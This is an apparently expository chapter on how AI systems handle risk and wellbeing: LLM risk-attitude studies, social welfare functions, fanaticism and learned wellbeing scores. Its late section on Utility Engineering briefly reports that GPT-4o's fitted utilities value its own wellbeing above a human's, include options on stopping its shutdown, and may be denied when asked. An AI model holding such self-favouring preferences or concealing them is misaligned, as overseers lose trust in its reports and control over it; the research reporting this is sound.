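A model that gives advice will lean towards caution or boldness even if nobody chose its attitude to risk. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 100 people. The tasks were steering a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently a patient needed care and dividing money between investments. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels from most cautious to most aggressive. Comparing decisions made at the same danger rating separates participants who miss a risk from those who notice and accept it.

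The models covered a narrow part of the human range. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback moves models towards an average attitude, but they can't test this from behaviour alone. Six models would also tend to cover a narrower range than 100 people anyway.

They also report that a model's caution relative to other models carries over between tasks. Five of the six models rank in the same order in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the others was only 0.33, which could easily be due to chance. One exception among six models is a lot, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model that is cautious about patients will be cautious elsewhere.

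In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others entered only about 18% to 23%. The differences persisted when the models played one another, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini widened. As the cost of playing rose from 10 chips to 200, most models entered fewer hands, but Gemini hardly changed.

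Neither experiment isolates the kind of attitude to risk that a wellbeing function needs. In the medical task, the rules penalised underestimating a patient's needs more than overestimating them, so a system that maximised its expected score would also have been cautious. In poker, entering more hands may be good strategy. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands at the mixed tables and Gemini won 8%, though winning more hands doesn't always mean winning more chips.

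A more direct test would give a model the student's wellbeing totals and raise the course's chance of success in small steps, much as Holt and Laury did with people and cash prizes. A model that maximised expected wellbeing would start recommending the course at 56%, and one that followed Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² would start at about 75%. Repeating the test with the outcomes described as gains and then as losses would show whether the model's attitude to risk changes with the wording, as people's does.

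## Scoring uncertain outcomes for many people

An assistant can ask a student how much the bad case matters because only the student's life is at stake. When an action affects many people, the assistant can't ask everyone, and they might disagree. It needs a social welfare function to combine their wellbeing into one number. Hendrycks suggests in *Social Welfare Functions*, a section of his textbook, that such functions could help beneficial AI systems make decisions. Choosing one is harder when outcomes are uncertain, because the assistant can apply the function either to people's prospects or to how they end up.

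### Three ways to combine people

Suppose n people have lifetime wellbeing w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. The utilitarian function adds the numbers up:

U = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

The prioritarian function, as Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, defines it, transforms each number before adding:

P = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. An extra point of wellbeing always improves the total, but it improves it more if it goes to someone worse off. The maximin function looks only at the worst-off person:

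M = min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ).

A variant called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on.

If one person has 10 and another has 0, the utilitarian total is 10, the same as if both had 5. With g(w) = √w, the unequal outcome scores 3.16 and the equal one 4.47. Giving both people 2.5 would also score 3.16, so by this prioritarian function, removing the inequality is worth losing up to half the total wellbeing. Economists call 2.5 the equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Maximin ranks any equal level above 0 higher than the unequal outcome.

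### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi thought that modest assumptions about risk lead to the utilitarian function. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, presented what is now known as the aggregation theorem. Greaves states it for a fixed population, with three premises:

1. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys expected utility theory.
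2. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person does too.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

We can therefore represent the overall ranking by adding up people's expected von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers derived from rankings of gambles.

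A case with two people, Ann and Bob, shows why. Let V(a, b) be the overall value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b. Compare a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) with a coin toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0). Both tosses give each person an even chance of 10 or 0, so by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the first premise, we can write their values as averages:

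½V(10, 0) + ½V(0, 10) = ½V(10, 10) + ½V(0, 0).

Rearranging gives V(10, 10) − V(10, 0) = V(0, 10) − V(0, 0). Raising Bob from 0 to 10 therefore adds the same value whether Ann has 10 or 0. Someone who cares about inequality would deny this, because helping Bob removes an inequality when Ann has 10 and creates one when she has 0.

Sen and Weymark object that the theorem adds up utilities, which need not measure wellbeing. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is only ordinal, whereas utilitarianism requires a cardinal scale. Suppose everyone is risk-averse about wellbeing, and each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. Adding up utilities then means adding up square roots of wellbeing, which is the prioritarian function above, so all the theorem's premises could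 be true even if utilitarianism is false.

Harsanyi replied in a 1977 rejoinder, which Greaves quotes, that Sen's terminology would only disguise the fact that we are utilitarians. Greaves sides with Harsanyi and considers the dispute largely verbal, while Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) try to answer Sen by adding assumptions to the theorem. Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that even if utility measures wellbeing, the theorem establishes only a weighted sum of people's points and doesn't determine the weights, so Ann's points might count double.

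Scores from surveys may not be the utilities that the theorem adds up. The examples below assume that expected wellbeing correctly measures how good a prospect is for one person, to keep the question of how to combine different people's wellbeing separate from individual attitudes to risk.

### A coin toss for two people

Suppose an AI has to choose between three prospects:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
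|---|---|---|
| X | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10 |
| Y | Both 10 | Both 0 |
| Z | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 10, Bob 0 |

Each has an expected total of 10, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. But X gives Bob a fair chance and Z gives him none. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) used a case like this to argue that tossing a coin for a prize is better than giving it to one person outright.

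That judgement conflicts with the first premise. An impartial judge should consider Z exactly as good as its mirror image, in which Bob gets the 10. X is a coin toss between those two outcomes, and in expected utility theory a toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either one.

Broome responds by counting the unfairness as part of the outcome. If being denied a chance is bad for Bob, he ends up below 0 in Z, so X has the higher expected total and the theorem still holds. This seems a reasonable way to keep the theorem, but it makes scoring harder because the function would have to account for how an outcome came about as well as what everyone ended up with.

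The other option is to change where the concern for the worse off enters. An ex ante rule calculates each person's expected wellbeing first and then applies the social welfare function to those expectations. An ex post rule applies the function to each possible final distribution and then takes the expected value. With g(w) = √w, the results are:

| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 10 | 10 | 10 |
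| Ex ante prioritarian | 4.47 | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Ex post maximin | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The ex ante rule matches Diamond's judgment but ranks X and Y equally, although X always ends in inequality and Y never does. The last two rules rank Y above X for that reason, but they rank X and Z equally because both end with one person at 10 and the other at 0. The ordinary ex post prioritarian rule ranks all three equally.

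### The trouble with looking beforehand

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, objects that an ex ante rule can rank an option first even when that option is certain to score worse than the alternative once the outcome is known. Suppose the alternative to X gives Ann and Bob 4.9 each for certain. X gives each an expected 5, so it scores higher under the ex ante rule, at 4.47 against 4.43. But however the coin lands, one person will have 10 and the other 0, which scores 3.16 under the same rule, less than the alternative's 4.43.

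His larger example is a change in the climate that will help either the high latitudes or the low latitudes and harm the other. Both results are much worse than no change because they are so unequal. But an ex ante rule counts the change as harmless if each person's expected wellbeing stays the same.

Another problem is when to stop tossing. Once the coin in X has landed heads, the AI faces Z, and if it applies the ex ante rule afresh, it will toss again. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that the rule can take the past into account, so one fair toss is enough. This works as long as the AI keeps a record of the first toss.

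### The trouble with looking afterwards

The ex post prioritarian rule has the opposite fault, because it can select an option that is worse for everyone in expectation. Ann and Bob each expect 5 from Y, and they will be equal whatever happens. But the rule scores Y at 3.16 and a certain 3 each at 3.46, so it selects the certain outcome. According to Voorhoeve's review, *Matthew D. Adler* (2013), Adler recommends a rule of this kind for large public policies, with the goal of maximising the expected value of a prioritarian function.

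A prioritarian could reply that a person at 0 has an especially strong claim to help, even if that person would have accepted the risk. Fleurbaey finds this hard to justify when there is no inequality, since it makes the rule more cautious than the people it is supposed to benefit. The practical effect depends on the numbers. The student's possible totals are far above zero and fairly close together, so the square root raised the required chance of success only slightly, from 56% to 58%.

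The case for overriding people's expectations is stronger when inequality is certain. Ann and Bob both prefer X to 4.9 each, but only because neither knows how the coin will land. If they knew, one of them would object. Fleurbaey argues that we should normally give informed preferences precedence over uninformed ones, so their shared preference for X counts for little. In Y, however, they would still agree with each other after learning the result.

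The expected equally distributed equivalent treats the two cases differently in just this way. For each possible result, it finds the equal level that would be as good as the actual distribution:

e = g⁻¹((g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)) / n).

It then averages these levels by probability. In Y, e is simply what everybody gets, so the rule follows their expected wellbeing and prefers Y to 3 each. In X, e is 2.5 on heads and on tails, so the rule prefers 4.9 each. Fleurbaey proves that a continuous ranking must take this form if it meets three conditions:

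- If one prospect would be better than another whatever happens, it is better.
- If everyone always ends up equal and everyone's expected wellbeing rises, the prospect improves.
- If there is no risk and everyone gains, the outcome improves.

### People who have nothing at stake

This rule also has a drawback, because people whom a choice doesn't affect can change how the options rank. Suppose Bob has 5 whatever happens, and Ann can have 5 for certain or toss a coin for 12 or 0. The toss gives her an expected 6. The equally distributed equivalent is about 8.1 if she wins and 1.25 if she loses, an average of 4.7, so the rule ranks the toss below the certain option, which scores 5. It would rank the toss higher if Ann were the only person, or if Bob's outcome always matched hers.

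The same thing happens with people who have died, since nothing we choose now can change how well their lives went. How well off people were in past centuries could then affect which risks we should take today. We could leave the dead out of the calculation, but Fleurbaey notes that the ranking would then depend on when someone made it.

No concern for equality can avoid this problem and still satisfy the first of the three conditions. Suppose we require that when some people share a risk equally and nobody else is affected, the ranking follows those people's expected wellbeing. Then:

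1. A toss that gives Ann 10.1 or 0.1 while Bob keeps 5 is better than 5 each, because Ann's expected wellbeing is 5.1.
2. Having 5 each is better than a toss that gives both of them 7.4 or both 2.4, because each would expect only 4.9.
3. So the first toss is better than the second.

But using the square root, the second toss gives the better distribution on both heads (7.4 each instead of 10.1 and 5) and tails (2.4 each instead of 0.1 and 5), so it should be at least as good overall. With smaller differences, the contradiction arises for any degree of concern about inequality. Fleurbaey shows that these requirements imply a weighted sum of people's expected wellbeing, using weaker premises than Harsanyi did.

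Utilitarianism is therefore the easiest rule to apply consistently, and it lets a system ignore everyone its decisions don't affect. However, it gives no reason to reject Z.

### One system, a million students

X and Y differ only in how Ann's and Bob's outcomes are correlated. In X, Ann wins exactly when Bob loses, while in Y they win and lose together. Correlation matters much more when one AI system makes the same choice for millions of people.

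Suppose an assistant advises a million students who each face the earlier choice between a certain 24 points and a course that leads to 28 points with probability 0.7 and 19 otherwise. If they all take the course and their outcomes are independent, about 700,000 will do well and 300,000 badly, give or take a thousand. But the students might share the risk. If the assistant has misjudged the demand for graduates, for example, everyone who took its advice could do badly. Each student's individual prospects are the same in both cases.

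The table shows how three rules score the advice to take the course, in points per student. The last rule applies Buchak's formula, with r(p) = p², to the average wellbeing of the whole group.

| Rule | Independent luck | Shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wellbeing | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 25.1 | 25.3 |
| Buchak's rule on the group's average | 25.3 | 23.4 |

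A system that gives weight to equality scores shared luck slightly higher, because nobody falls behind anybody else. A system that is risk-averse about the total would reject the course if luck is shared, since 23.4 is below 24, and recommend it if luck is independent. The argument that gains and losses even out over many choices also fails when luck is shared, because a million students then amount to one very large bet.

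Many people would feel that a 30% chance of failing everyone is worse than failing 30% of people for certain. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from worrying that a catastrophe would also harm later generations. If so, the outcome scores should include those harms. They should also include the harm to students of having no more successful friends to turn to for help if everybody failed at once. He also cites Ralph Keeney's argument that avoiding catastrophes for their own sake concentrates risk on some individuals. A system could rule out a collective disaster by picking 300,000 students in advance to do badly, but that would be as unfair as Z.

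Even for a utilitarian, a forecast made for one student may not hold for a million. If they all take the same course, they will compete for the same jobs, and the 0.7 may fall. Every copy of an assistant also makes the same mistake, while human advisers would make different ones. So the system needs to forecast the effects of giving the same advice to everyone, including how people's outcomes are correlated, which adding up a million separate forecasts would leave out.

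### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

A function that adds up wellbeing across people has no natural maximum, because there could always be more people. Suppose one action is certain to produce 1,000 units of wellbeing, and another has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of producing 10²⁰ units. The second has an expected value of 100,000 units, so a system that maximises expected wellbeing would choose it, even though it would almost certainly produce no wellbeing.

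*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that avoiding this result has serious drawbacks too. In its example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by 0.1%. Each trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and you die that night.

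Any theory of how good uncertain prospects are must have at least one of three unattractive properties:

- Timidity: sometimes no finite increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- Recklessness: for any finite payoff, however good, and any probability, however small, there is some larger finite payoff for which it is better to take that chance than to have the first payoff for certain.
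- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's trades, starting with a guaranteed payoff. If the theory isn't timid, some larger payoff always makes a slightly lower probability worth accepting. A finite number of these trades can make the probability as low as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

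A wellbeing function that gives every action a single number can't be non-transitive, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. It therefore has to be timid or reckless.

Maximising expected wellbeing without a cap is reckless, meaning that a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff can outweigh any smaller benefit, even a certain one. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't automatically prevent this, since the priority-weighted total can still grow without limit as the number of people grows. Recklessness also implies that any chance of infinite wellbeing, however small, would outweigh any finite benefit, because an infinite payoff must be at least as good as a finite one at the same probability.

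Problems can also arise when every possible payoff is finite. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so the gamble is better than every result it could have. Two separate gambles of this kind are equally good at the start, but once you knew the result of the first, you would want to exchange it for the unplayed second gamble, whatever the result was.

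Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings will depend on remote events that their choice can't affect, even events in ancient Egypt. And their rankings will often differ from the ones they already know they would adopt if they learned more.

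### Capping the score

One way to be timid is to cap the score. Suppose a system scores the world at

100 × T / (T + 1,000),

where T is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The score can never reach 100, so no prize is large enough to justify an arbitrarily small chance of it. But if T would otherwise be 0, adding 1,000 units raises the score by 50 points, and if T would otherwise be 1,000,000, the same benefit raises it by about 0.0001. The value of helping people would depend on how well things had gone in distant places or long ago.

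A capped score can still favor some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, the world's score is already near the cap, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. An action that helps just a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, might then score higher.

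A floor on the score for bad outcomes seems even harder to defend. Near the floor, additional suffering barely changes the score, so a system might prefer a 1% chance of torment for a billion people to a 1.01% chance of torment for a million.

A builder who is unsure whether to cap the score cannot solve the problem by averaging the capped and uncapped scores. Even if the uncapped score has a weight of only 1%, the average is unbounded, so a large enough prize will still justify a gamble, however small the chance of winning.

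### Ignoring small chances

The other common proposal is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. A simple version fails because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. "Ten more happy years" might have a probability of ½, but each specific way those years could go has a tiny probability, so the rule would ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ranking a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes at both ends, up to a threshold probability, except to break ties. The repaired rule ranks ordinary gambles sensibly but gives very strange results near the threshold. For example, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

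Another of their examples is a problem for every timid rule. A mechanism has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a redesign would save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% failure rate, and would still save 999 if it failed. That seems clearly better. Repeat the improvement 1,000 times, keeping the failure rate at 1% but each time saving ten times as many lives in the normal case and one fewer after a failure. The final design has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if it fails. Any timid rule implies, in some case of this kind, that the final design is no better than the original, even though every step seemed clearly better than the last.

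Ignoring small chances is especially dangerous for a system that acts very often. If an assistant disregards any harm with a probability below one in a million, it will disregard a one-in-two-million chance that a reply leads to someone's death. If it sends 200 million such replies, about 100 people will die. The assistant would take these deaths into account only if it applied the threshold to all the replies together, as a single policy.

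## Learning to score situations from human comparisons

A system needs a score for each outcome before it can apply any rule for handling risk or combining different people's wellbeing. There are too many outcomes to score by hand, so researchers have trained neural networks to produce the scores. People find it easier to say which of two situations is more pleasant than to rate each one on a numerical scale, and different people's answers agree more often. On a coarse scale, people also often give the same rating to two situations that differ slightly.

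### Turning comparisons into scores

The network reads one description at a time, s, and returns one number, U(s). Suppose people say that situation s₁ is more pleasant than s₂. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)) is the network's estimate of how likely people are to rank s₁ above s₂. If people ranked s₁ above s₂ and the network scores them 2 and 1, the estimate is 73% and the loss is 0.31, while with the scores swapped, the estimate is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Each training step adjusts the network to raise the first score and lower the second, with larger adjustments when the estimate was further from the human answer. After training on thousands of pairs, the network can score descriptions that nobody has compared.

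The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary.

The size of a difference does affect the loss, but it reflects how much people agree, not how much better one situation is. If a fraction p of people prefer s₁ to s₂, the average loss for that pair is lowest when

U(s₁) − U(s₂) = log(p / (1 − p)).

If people are evenly split between two situations, the gap between their scores is zero. If 90% prefer the same one, the gap is 2.2, and if 99% do, it is 4.6. Almost everyone would rather find £11 than £10, so this formula gives the two very different scores, although the extra pound hardly matters. If people are evenly split between living in a city and living in the country, the formula gives both the same score, although the choice could matter enormously to each person.

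If the training data contain only one agreed answer for each pair, p is effectively 1 and a larger gap always reduces the loss. The final gap between the scores then depends partly on technical choices, such as when the developer stops training.

### Short scenarios in text

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) uses this method in one part of ETHICS, a dataset for testing what language models know about morality. That part covers utilitarianism and has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Online workers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, judging as a typical person from the US would. In the better scenario of one pair, someone bites into an apple that looks sweet but tastes sour. The worse scenario is the same except that the person bites into a capsule of laundry detergent.

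Seven other workers then ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers kept a set only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it. They tested models on an ordinary set of pairs and on a hard set made up of examples that two smaller networks tended to get wrong. A model is less likely to succeed on the hard set by using superficial clues.

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
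| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Averaging the words, ignoring their order | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-large | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |

A method that ignores word order gets about two thirds of the pairs in the ordinary test right, so much of the accuracy on that test requires little understanding of the situations. On the hard test, the same method and BERT-large do slightly worse than guessing.

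GPT-3 is the only language model in the table that the researchers didn't train on the comparisons. They showed it a few activities with ratings from 1 to 10 and had it rate each new scenario. It still did better on the hard test than RoBERTa-large, which suggests that a model can learn a lot from ordinary text about what people find pleasant.

The table reports each model's best run on each test, so the results look slightly better than those of a typical run. The models are from 2020 or earlier, and language models have improved so much since then that these figures are now mainly of historical interest. But higher accuracy wouldn't change what the scores mean. A model that ranked every pair correctly could still have an arbitrary zero point, and the gaps between its scores could still reflect how much people agree on the rankings.

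### Silent video clips

Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, applied the same loss to video. Their Video to Valence dataset contains 26,670 clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging about 14 seconds each. The researchers removed the sound so that models would learn from what happens in a clip rather than from its soundtrack. *Happiness* mistakenly describes the model as learning from auditory cues too.

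Nine raters compared each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least eight agreed. The best model for pairs matched the raters on 86.7% of the test pairs. Much of this accuracy depended on earlier training to recognise actions in videos, since the same network without that training matched the raters on only 63.4%.

The model also had to put lists of three or four clips in order. It got the whole order right for 44.6% of the lists, compared with 17% for guessing. This is lower than its 86.7% accuracy on pairs would suggest. A list of three clips contains two neighbouring pairs, so a model that got 86.7% of those pairs right would order at least 73% of such lists correctly, however its errors were distributed. For lists of four, the figure would be at least 60%. The comparisons within the lists must therefore have been harder than average. Accuracy on lists matters because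 an AI system usually has to choose between more than two actions.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how well viewers' reported emotions predicted the rankings. Joy alone predicted 51% of the pairs, hardly better than guessing, while a combination of 27 emotions predicted 89.6%. Joy would therefore be nearly useless as a proxy for pleasantness on these pairs, many of which the researchers chose because the differences weren't obvious.

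The labels describe the viewer's experience, not that of the people on screen. A clip of someone falling off a skateboard might be pleasant to watch even if the fall hurt the skateboarder. The instructions did suggest that raters imagine standing next to the person filming, but a bystander might also enjoy watching the fall.

The instructions also asked which clip other raters would find more pleasant, so someone with unusual tastes had a reason to report the conventional answer. Mazeika and colleagues discourage deploying models trained on their data, because most of the raters were from the US and the labels don't account for differences between cultures or individuals.

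### Reading the trolley scores

The textbook's main example of a learned wellbeing model is a trolley problem. A train is heading towards three people, and someone can pull a lever to make it hit one person on another track instead. The RoBERTa-large model from the ETHICS experiments scored the scenario ending "I pull the lever" at −4.6 and the one ending "I don't pull the lever" at −7.9. *Happiness* infers that pulling the lever increases wellbeing according to this function. Hendrycks and colleagues say the ranking is consistent with utilitarianism.

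Under the loss function, the gap of 3.3 between the scores means that the model assigns a probability of about 96%, or σ(3.3), to people ranking pulling the lever as more pleasant than not pulling it. The gap doesn't mean that pulling the lever produces 3.3 units of wellbeing, and we can't tell from the scores whether either situation is above or below a neutral level.

The ranking also concerns only the wellbeing of the narrator, who stands beside the lever. The workers who made the training labels judged how pleasant a scenario would be for the person in it. Watching three people die after doing nothing might well feel worse than causing one death to save three. That would explain the ranking even if the model gave no weight to the people on the tracks.

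Other scores from the same model fit this interpretation. It gives 8.8 to saving 1,000 lives, 9.0 to saving 10,000, 9.337 to saving 100,000 and 9.338 to saving a million. These scores are quite believable as a forecast of how the rescuer would feel, but absurd as a sum of wellbeing, because the last 900,000 lives add only 0.001. Similarly, the model gives −10.9 to seeing one starving child and −7.8 to seeing lots of starving people. Both scenarios have one observer, so there is no reason to multiply a forecast of that person's feelings by the number of people who are starving.

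The 96% figure isn't reliable either. The table applies the same conversion to some of the model's other scores.

| Higher-scored situation | Lower-scored situation | Gap | Implied confidence in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the lever | Not pulling it | 3.3 | 96% |
| Winning $100,000 | Winning $101,101 | 3.7 | 98% |
| My cup is half full | My cup is half empty | 1.9 | 87% |
| Winning $100,000 | Winning $101,000 | 0.3 | 57% |

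The model ranks winning $100,000 above winning $101,101, and it is more confident in that ranking than in its ranking of the two trolley scenarios. It also scores the half-full and half-empty cups differently, though they contain the same amount, so it must be responding to the wording. Wording could affect the trolley scores too, since the two scenarios differ only in whether the last sentence contains "don't".

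The model also gives everyone on Earth dying a higher score than getting into a severe car accident. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to insensitivity to the scale of an event. A system that had to protect people could not use a score that ranks human extinction above a car crash, even if a sudden death hurts less than a serious injury. The model also has no option to abstain, so it will score even a meaningless string of letters.

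### What the labels leave out

Both datasets leave out the comparisons that people disagree about most. If nine people chose between two clips at random, eight or more would agree only about 4% of the time. If 70% of people preferred one clip, eight or more in a sample of nine would agree about a fifth of the time. If 95% preferred it, they would agree 93% of the time.

This filter makes sense for a test, which needs correct answers. But a system trained on the filtered pairs learns that people nearly always agree, and it misses the useful information in the discarded pairs. For example, if six raters choose one clip and three choose the other, the formula above suggests a gap of log 2, or about 0.7, which a network could learn from the votes.

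A model may not recognise disputed cases by itself. In another part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 scenarios where people were split over whether someone had done wrong, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear cases. Given one scenario of each kind, the best model was less certain about the disputed one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to check.

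Long-term wellbeing is missing for a different reason. The raters judged how pleasant a short scenario or clip was, and nobody followed anyone's life afterwards. Suppose one scenario describes the student from the earlier example having a comfortable year, and another describes the hard first year of the course. Most people would correctly call the comfortable year more pleasant. A network trained on that answer would score the course lower, because the label doesn't reflect the three years that follow.

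The model's score for a mother promising her child $10 falls as the payment is delayed, but the human comparisons don't determine a discount rate. The score is 6.3 for $10 today, 6.0 for $10 tomorrow and 4.8 for $10 next month. Dividing 4.8 by 6.3 would imply that a month's wait reduces the value by 24%. But adding 10 to every score changes no ranking and leaves the training loss the same, and the reduction from 16.3 to 14.8 is only 9%.

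A researcher could describe all four years in each scenario and ask raters which life they would prefer. This would be an improvement, as long as the descriptions include what the later years are like. If raters have to imagine those years, their mistakes about how people adapt will end up in the scores.

Neither dataset's instructions asked people to weigh probabilities, so these models also learned no principled way to adjust for risk. Calculating expected values requires comparable differences between scores, which rankings of guaranteed outcomes don't provide, so researchers would have to include gambles in the comparisons. The workers could say, for example, whether they would rather stay put for certain or take the course with a 70% chance of success. Scores learned from such choices would already reflect attitudes to risk, so the builder shouldn't adjust them for risk again.

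### Fitting scores to a language model's own choices

Later, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted scores to comparisons made by language models instead of people. It gave 23 models pairs of statements about the world and had them choose which they would prefer to be true. The 500 statements ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten with each option first, and calculated how often the model chose each option. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance v(x), and fitted these to the choices using

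P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(v(x) + v(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to the method above, except that Φ replaces σ and some outcomes can have more variable utilities than others. It also uses the proportion of choices for each pair, so hesitation affects the fit.

Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted its more frequent choice in 92.0% of the pairs held back from the fit. The same procedure reached 50.3% on random answers. So GPT-4o's choices have a lot of structure, and a single ranking captures most of it. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

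Even if they are right, these utilities are not a wellbeing function. The model is prompted to choose which state of the world it would prefer, and some of the options concern the AI itself, such as stopping an attempt to shut it down. An outcome could score highly without benefiting any person. To measure a model's knowledge of human wellbeing, researchers would have to ask it which outcome leaves a particular person better off.

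The experiments cover probability and delay, which the human comparisons left out. To test how the models treat probability, the researchers included lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The difference tended to be smaller for models with better scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (a correlation of −0.87). The trend also appeared when the prompt gave no probabilities (−0.68). For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

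The distances between a capable model's utilities help predict its choices between gambles, which is some evidence that those distances are meaningful. It doesn't show that the model maximises expected wellbeing, because a model could treat gambles consistently and still be much more cautious about people's wellbeing than those people would want.

To test how the models treat delay, the researchers offered them $1,000 now or a different amount in 1 to 60 months, and found the later amount that each model valued the same as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve, on which value falls by the same percentage every month, fit badly. The hyperbolic curve fit better for models with higher MMLU scores, while the exponential fit hardly changed. This comparison excludes models whose answers were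 too inconsistent to produce a curve.

Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But hyperbolic discounting also makes a system change its mind. Suppose a payment n months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. Then $1,000 now is better than $1,080 in a month, which is worth $982. But $1,080 in 13 months is worth $470, while $1,000 in 12 months is worth $455. A system with this discount would plan to wait for the larger payment, then abandon the plan a year later. The experiment also concerned money, which people can invest or spend, so it didn't measure how much a model would discount later wellbeing.

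The most striking results are what the researchers call exchange rates. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences when asked directly. To get these figures, the researchers fitted a curve for each group,

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives or years of healthy life. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10.

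Because the curve flattens so quickly, a small difference in utility can produce a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same slope, a = 0.2, a ten-to-one exchange rate requires a utility difference of only 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. If every outcome also has a variance of 1, the model would choose the higher-scored country in only 63% of comparisons between equal numbers of lives. These invented numbers show how a moderate bias in individual choices can look like a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one. Even a moderate bias would be unacceptable in a system that helped allocate medical care.

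The method also forces a choice between two options, so it can't distinguish a judgement that they are equally good from the lack of any judgement. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders gives 50%, and the fit treats the model as indifferent. A model that has no view, or considers the options impossible to compare, may get the same result.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that models may also start from different assumptions about the world. If a model already believes that cancer has been cured, it may place little value on learning this. The exchange rates could have a similar flaw if the model's choices partly reflect what it expects to happen in each country.

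GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors or placed them after long stretches of computer code. One odd prompt is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole ranking. These checks don't address the problems of forced choice or background assumptions, which could be present in every version.

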